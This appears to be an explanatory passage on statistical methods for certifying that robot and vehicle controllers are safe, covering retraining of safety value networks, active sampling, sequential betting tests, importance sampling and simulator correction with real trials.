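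Lin and Bansal correct the network before the test. They run the controller from sampled starting states and retrain the network to predict the score of each rollout. The retrained network should give the pocket of failing states a negative value, so a low level excludes the pocket and keeps the rest. This changes the shape of the candidate set but not the controller.

The retraining penalises overestimates of safety 1,000 times as heavily as underestimates of the same size. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, an overestimate of 0.003 is penalised about as much as an underestimate of 0.1. To avoid overfitting, Lin and Bansal test versions of the network on a separate validation sample and keep the one whose highest value for any unsafe state is lowest. This highest value roughly determines how strict the level must be.

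They then looked for the largest set with ε = 10⁻⁴ at β = 10⁻¹⁶, with and without retraining.

| System | State variables | Certified volume before retraining | Certified volume after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding one another | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

The gain was largest where the original network was worst. In the plain rocket landing, from most of the recovered states, the rocket leaves the region used in training before it lands. The network's values were wrong outside that region but still in the right order, so the controller steered well from states that the original set excluded.

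Retraining lowers k for a set of a given size without changing N or β. It needs no new assumption, but it needs extra rollouts for training and validation. The final test needs fresh rollouts, as it does after any search for a level, and at these settings that means at least 368,000 even if none fails. The controller limits the gain, because even a perfect prediction of its failures cannot add a state to the set if the controller fails from that state.

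### Choosing which states to simulate

Retraining needs fewer rollouts if the engineer picks informative ones, but the picked states are not independent draws, so the binomial sum does not apply to them. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) adapts an earlier algorithm to obtain a guarantee for such a process.

Pick-to-Learn, the original algorithm, starts with a large set of labelled examples and an initial model. It finds the example on which the model does worst, adds it to a short list, retrains the model on the list, and repeats until the model does well on every example not on the list. If ten of 4,000 examples are enough, the final model depends only on those ten, and the other 3,990 act as a test it has passed. The bound on the model's error on new examples therefore grows with the length of the list.

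For a controller, labelling an example means running a rollout, so labelling all 4,000 would use the rollouts the method is meant to save. Deglurkar and colleagues leave the large set unlabelled and estimate where the model is likely to be wrong. Their estimate is highest near the edge of the predicted safe set. To correct this estimate, they run rollouts from about 100 separate calibration states and apply split conformal prediction to the gap between estimated and actual error. In each round they simulate from the state with the highest corrected estimate and update the model, stopping when the corrected estimate is low everywhere.

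The final bound adds up the two sources of error:

P(new state misclassified) ≤ ε_list + α + τ

Here ε_list is the bound from the length of the list, α is the error rate of the conformal step, and τ is a tolerance for an unlucky calibration set. The confidence is 1 − β − δ, where δ is the allowed probability that the bound ε_list fails. Deglurkar and colleagues set β = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, so the bound holds with about 90 per cent confidence.

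The method was tested on a simulated race in which one drone has to overtake another and fly through a gate. The system has 12 state variables, but each test varied only two to four of them and fixed the rest. The passive baselines were Lin and Bansal's procedures, which draw states at random and choose a level. The method used fewer samples than every baseline except the smallest passive one, which wrongly excluded more safe states than the method did.

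| Variables that varied | α + τ | Bound from active sampling | Best passive bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.099–0.100 | 0.003–0.010 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.169–0.172 | 0.003–0.007 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.212 | 0.015 |

The best passive bound used the most samples, up to 1,000. It is also somewhat optimistic, because it is the smallest result from 80 combinations of level and sample size and was not corrected for that selection. Splitting β = 0.1 across the 80 combinations would raise the bound for 1,000 violation-free rollouts from 0.0023 to 0.0067.

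The conformal step accounts for at least four fifths of each active bound, so the short list contributes little. The passive bound limits the share of unsafe states inside the certified set, whereas the active bound limits the share of misclassified states in the whole sampled region, including safe states that the model classifies as unsafe. For safety alone, the active bound is weaker than it looks. If the predicted safe set fills 40 per cent of the region and all the errors are unsafe states inside it, a bound of 0.099 allows about a quarter of the set to be unsafe.

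The proof also has a weak point, because conformal prediction requires a model that does not depend on the calibration states. Deglurkar and colleagues reuse one calibration set in every round, and its results influence which state they pick next. They argue that this dependence is weak. Drawing fresh calibration states in each round would remove the dependence, but could take more than 6,000 rollouts over up to 70 rounds.

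A simpler method would be to pick states in any way, freeze the final model, and test it on 112 fresh random states, the number that the two-variable tests used for calibration. With up to six misclassified states, the ordinary binomial bound at 90 per cent confidence would be at most 0.099. Active sampling is better justified by the quality of the set it produces. Picking states near the edge gave lower rates of both kinds of misclassification than picking them at random. The active method can also change the shape of the set, whereas the passive baselines can only choose among the levels of the original value function. This flexibility mattered most for situations that the drone had rarely met in training.

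### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

An ordinary bound is invalid if an engineer watches the results come in and stops once they look good enough. In the earlier case, extending a failed test from 59 to 93 rollouts raised the chance of a false certificate from 5 to 7.5 per cent. If the engineer can keep sampling and checking indefinitely, the observed failure rate will eventually differ from the true one by more than any margin that shrinks like 1/√N. According to Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, someone can therefore choose stopping times at which the interval misses the true value with probability one. They found this misuse of ordinary bounds in most earlier work on verifying systems with unknown transition probabilities.

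A sequential test allows any number of looks. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets, rollout by rollout, against the claim that the controller's violation probability is ε or more. Take ε = 0.05. A safe run multiplies the capital by 1.04 and an unsafe run multiplies it by 0.24. If V is exactly 0.05, the average factor is

0.95 × 1.04 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 1

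so the game is fair, and if V is larger the gambler loses on average. A result from 1939, Ville's inequality, limits the chance that the capital in such a game ever reaches 1/β to at most β. With β = 0.05, the engineer can check after every run and certify V ≤ 0.05 as soon as the capital reaches 20.

| Unsafe runs so far | Rollouts needed, sequential test | Rollouts needed, test with a preset length |
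|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 59 |
| 1 | 114 | 93 |
| 2 | 152 | 124 |

The sequential test needs 23 to 31 per cent more rollouts than a preset test with the same number of failures, but the engineer does not have to guess the number of failures beforehand, and a failure only prolongs the test.

The saving appears when the controller is much safer than the claim. The boat's certificate, with ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, used 300,000 rollouts. Suppose V is really 0.0001. If the engineer sets the bets so that an unsafe run cuts the capital to a tenth, a safe run multiplies it by about 1.0009, and the capital reaches 10¹⁰ after about 34,000 rollouts on average. Most of that saving comes from the original test being larger than necessary, since an engineer who knew V in advance could choose a preset test of about 38,500 rollouts with a 90 per cent chance of passing. The bets also have to suit the controller.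 If V were 0.0005, the same bets would almost always shrink the capital towards zero in the long run, even though the claim is true, because the small gains from safe runs would not make up for the tenfold losses. The gambler may adjust the bets using earlier results, as practical methods do.

Reported reductions in the number of robot trials mostly come from comparisons between two controllers. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of a towel-folding policy 50 times each, with success rates of 56 and 92 per cent. Using any of three sequential tests, they could have concluded that the second version was better after 17 to 23 trials per version. For two policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68 and 76 per cent of 100 trials each, none of the three tests reached a decision. Snyder and colleagues' own test requires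 a maximum number of trials, chosen in advance. Tests that stay valid however many trials are run don't need this maximum, but they are less likely to detect a small difference within a fixed number of trials.

Kueffner and colleagues report that their tool needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best. Early stopping accounts for only part of that reduction, which also comes from better interval formulas and a new way of directing the simulation.

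#### A test for every update

Sequential tests also suit a controller that its developers keep replacing. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) train each new candidate in a simulator and test it before it runs in the real system, using real data from the current controller, which is already known to be safe. They weight each recorded step by the probability that the candidate would have taken the recorded actions up to that point, divided by the probability that the current controller took them. The weighted data give an estimate of the candidate's average cost, and the engineer approves the candidate once a betting bound on that cost falls below a limit.

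The total chance of ever approving an unsafe candidate must stay below a fixed budget, however many candidates are tested. Later tests therefore get smaller shares, since equal shares would use up any budget after finitely many tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets 1/2 of the budget, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on, which adds up to 1. With a budget of 0.075, the tenth test has a permitted error of about 0.0007. It needs 55 times as much capital as the first test, but the amount of data depends roughly on the logarithm of the capital, which is only 2.2 times as large. Tangri and Calliess save further samples by keeping the data when a candidate fails and by passing an approved candidate's share of the budget on to later tests.

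A poor simulator does not invalidate this guarantee, but it produces candidates that are unsafe or close to the limit, and these need more real data or never pass. In 20 training runs on each of three benchmarks, the method kept the cost within the limit and collected more reward than the other safe methods, though the "real" system was also a simulation in all three. The method assumes a known cap on the weights and cuts off any that exceed it, which makes the estimated cost too low and could let an unsafe candidate pass. The bound covers average cost, so it limits the probability of a violation only if the cost is defined as 1 for an unsafe run and 0 otherwise.

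### Sampling where failures are likely

When failures are rare, most rollouts add little information about the failure rate. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, 100,000 random rollouts contain ten failures on average, and the estimate has a relative error of about 1/√10, or 32 per cent.

Importance sampling draws more starts from the dangerous region and weights the results to correct for this. Suppose that all failures lie in a region that fills 1 per cent of the candidate set, and that one start in 100 fails there, so the overall failure probability is 10⁻⁴. If half of the starts are drawn from that region and half from the whole set, 50.5 per cent of all starts land in the region instead of 1 per cent. Each failure then counts with a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.0198. In 100,000 rollouts there are about 505 failures, and the estimate is 505 × 0.0198 / 100,000, or about 10⁻⁴. Its relative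 error falls to about 4.4 per cent, and ordinary sampling would need about five million rollouts to match that.

A bound with a stated confidence is harder to obtain. The outcomes are now weights instead of zeros and ones, so the binomial sum no longer applies. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a general inequality for bounded quantities:

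ε = m + √(2s² × ln(2/β)/N) + 7W × ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here m is the average of the weighted outcomes, s² is their variance, and W is the largest possible weight. Taking some draws from the whole set keeps W finite. If half of the draws come from the whole set, W is 2, the weight of a start outside the region. The table applies the formula to the example, with β = 0.05 and outcomes equal to their averages. The true failure probability is 100 per million.

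| Rollouts | Failures, ordinary sampling | Binomial bound, per million | Failures, importance sampling | Importance-sampling bound, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 170 | 505 | 284 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 118 | 5,050 | 121 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 105.4 | 50,500 | 102.9 |

With 100,000 rollouts the estimate is seven times as precise, but the bound is worse. Most of the excess comes from the last term of the formula, which allows for failures the sample missed outside the region. A sharper inequality would help only a little. If another 60 starts per million failed, scattered outside the region, all 100,000 rollouts would miss them about 5 per cent of the time, so no valid bound can fall much below 160 per million here. To go lower, the engineer needs more rollouts outside the region, or a proof that nothing fails there.

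Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, using a million rollouts and β = 10⁻⁶. Importance sampling gave a bound of 0.0138 and the binomial method gave 0.0143, while the true failure probability was about 0.0137. Failures were common enough that ordinary sampling would have found about 13,700 of them, so the test is weak evidence of how the method performs at failure rates near 10⁻⁴.

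The engineer also has to find the dangerous region first. Dietrich and colleagues do this with a statistical model that picks uncertain starts near the predicted edge of the failure region, and the search needs extra rollouts. For the quadrotor, the region they found missed some failures. The mixture keeps the bound valid in that case, but the missed failures have large weights and loosen it. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) warns that methods that learn the sampling distribution step by step become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions.

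### Correcting a simulator with a few real runs

For a physical robot, the scarce samples are real trials. Simulated runs are plentiful, but on their own they certify only the simulated robot. Badithela and colleagues use the real trials to measure the simulator's error. They run each real trial's setup in the simulator too, and they simulate many further setups with no real counterpart. Their estimate of the real average score is

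average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose the simulated average is 0.70, and in 60 pairs the real trials average 0.55 and their simulated counterparts 0.68. The correction is −0.13, so the estimate is 0.57. The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, however wrong the simulator is. A betting method like the one above turns the estimate into an interval with a stated confidence.

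The interval narrows only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores themselves. If both kinds of score have the same variance, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ) times that variance, where ρ is their correlation, so simulation helps only when ρ is above 0.5. The results fit this pattern. For the policy that learned to pick up a tomato, the correlation was 0.72 and the method saved over 25 per cent of the hardware trials. For a second policy, tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved a little over 20 per cent. From three of those positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and the method saved nothing.

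More simulated runs narrow the interval only up to a point, because the uncertainty of the correction depends on the 60 pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested up to 50,000 simulated runs for the second policy, but the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000.

The extra work is building a faithful copy of each setup. Badithela and colleagues made a 3D model of every real object from a photograph and averaged 100 simulated runs per object for the first policy. The guarantee also assumes that the real and the purely simulated setups come from the same distribution. The team had about 120 physical objects and drew the additional simulated objects from an online library of more than 2,100, after removing shapes with no real counterpart. If the library objects are easier to grasp than the real ones, the simulated average is too high, and the pairs cannot correct for that.

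This method also cannot certify that failures are rare with few real trials. Suppose a million simulated runs and 60 real trials all succeed. A fault that exists only in the real robot and causes failure in 4.9 per cent of runs would still not appear in any of the 60 trials about 5 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound on the real failure probability therefore cannot fall below 4.9 per cent, the same bound that the 60 trials give without a simulator.
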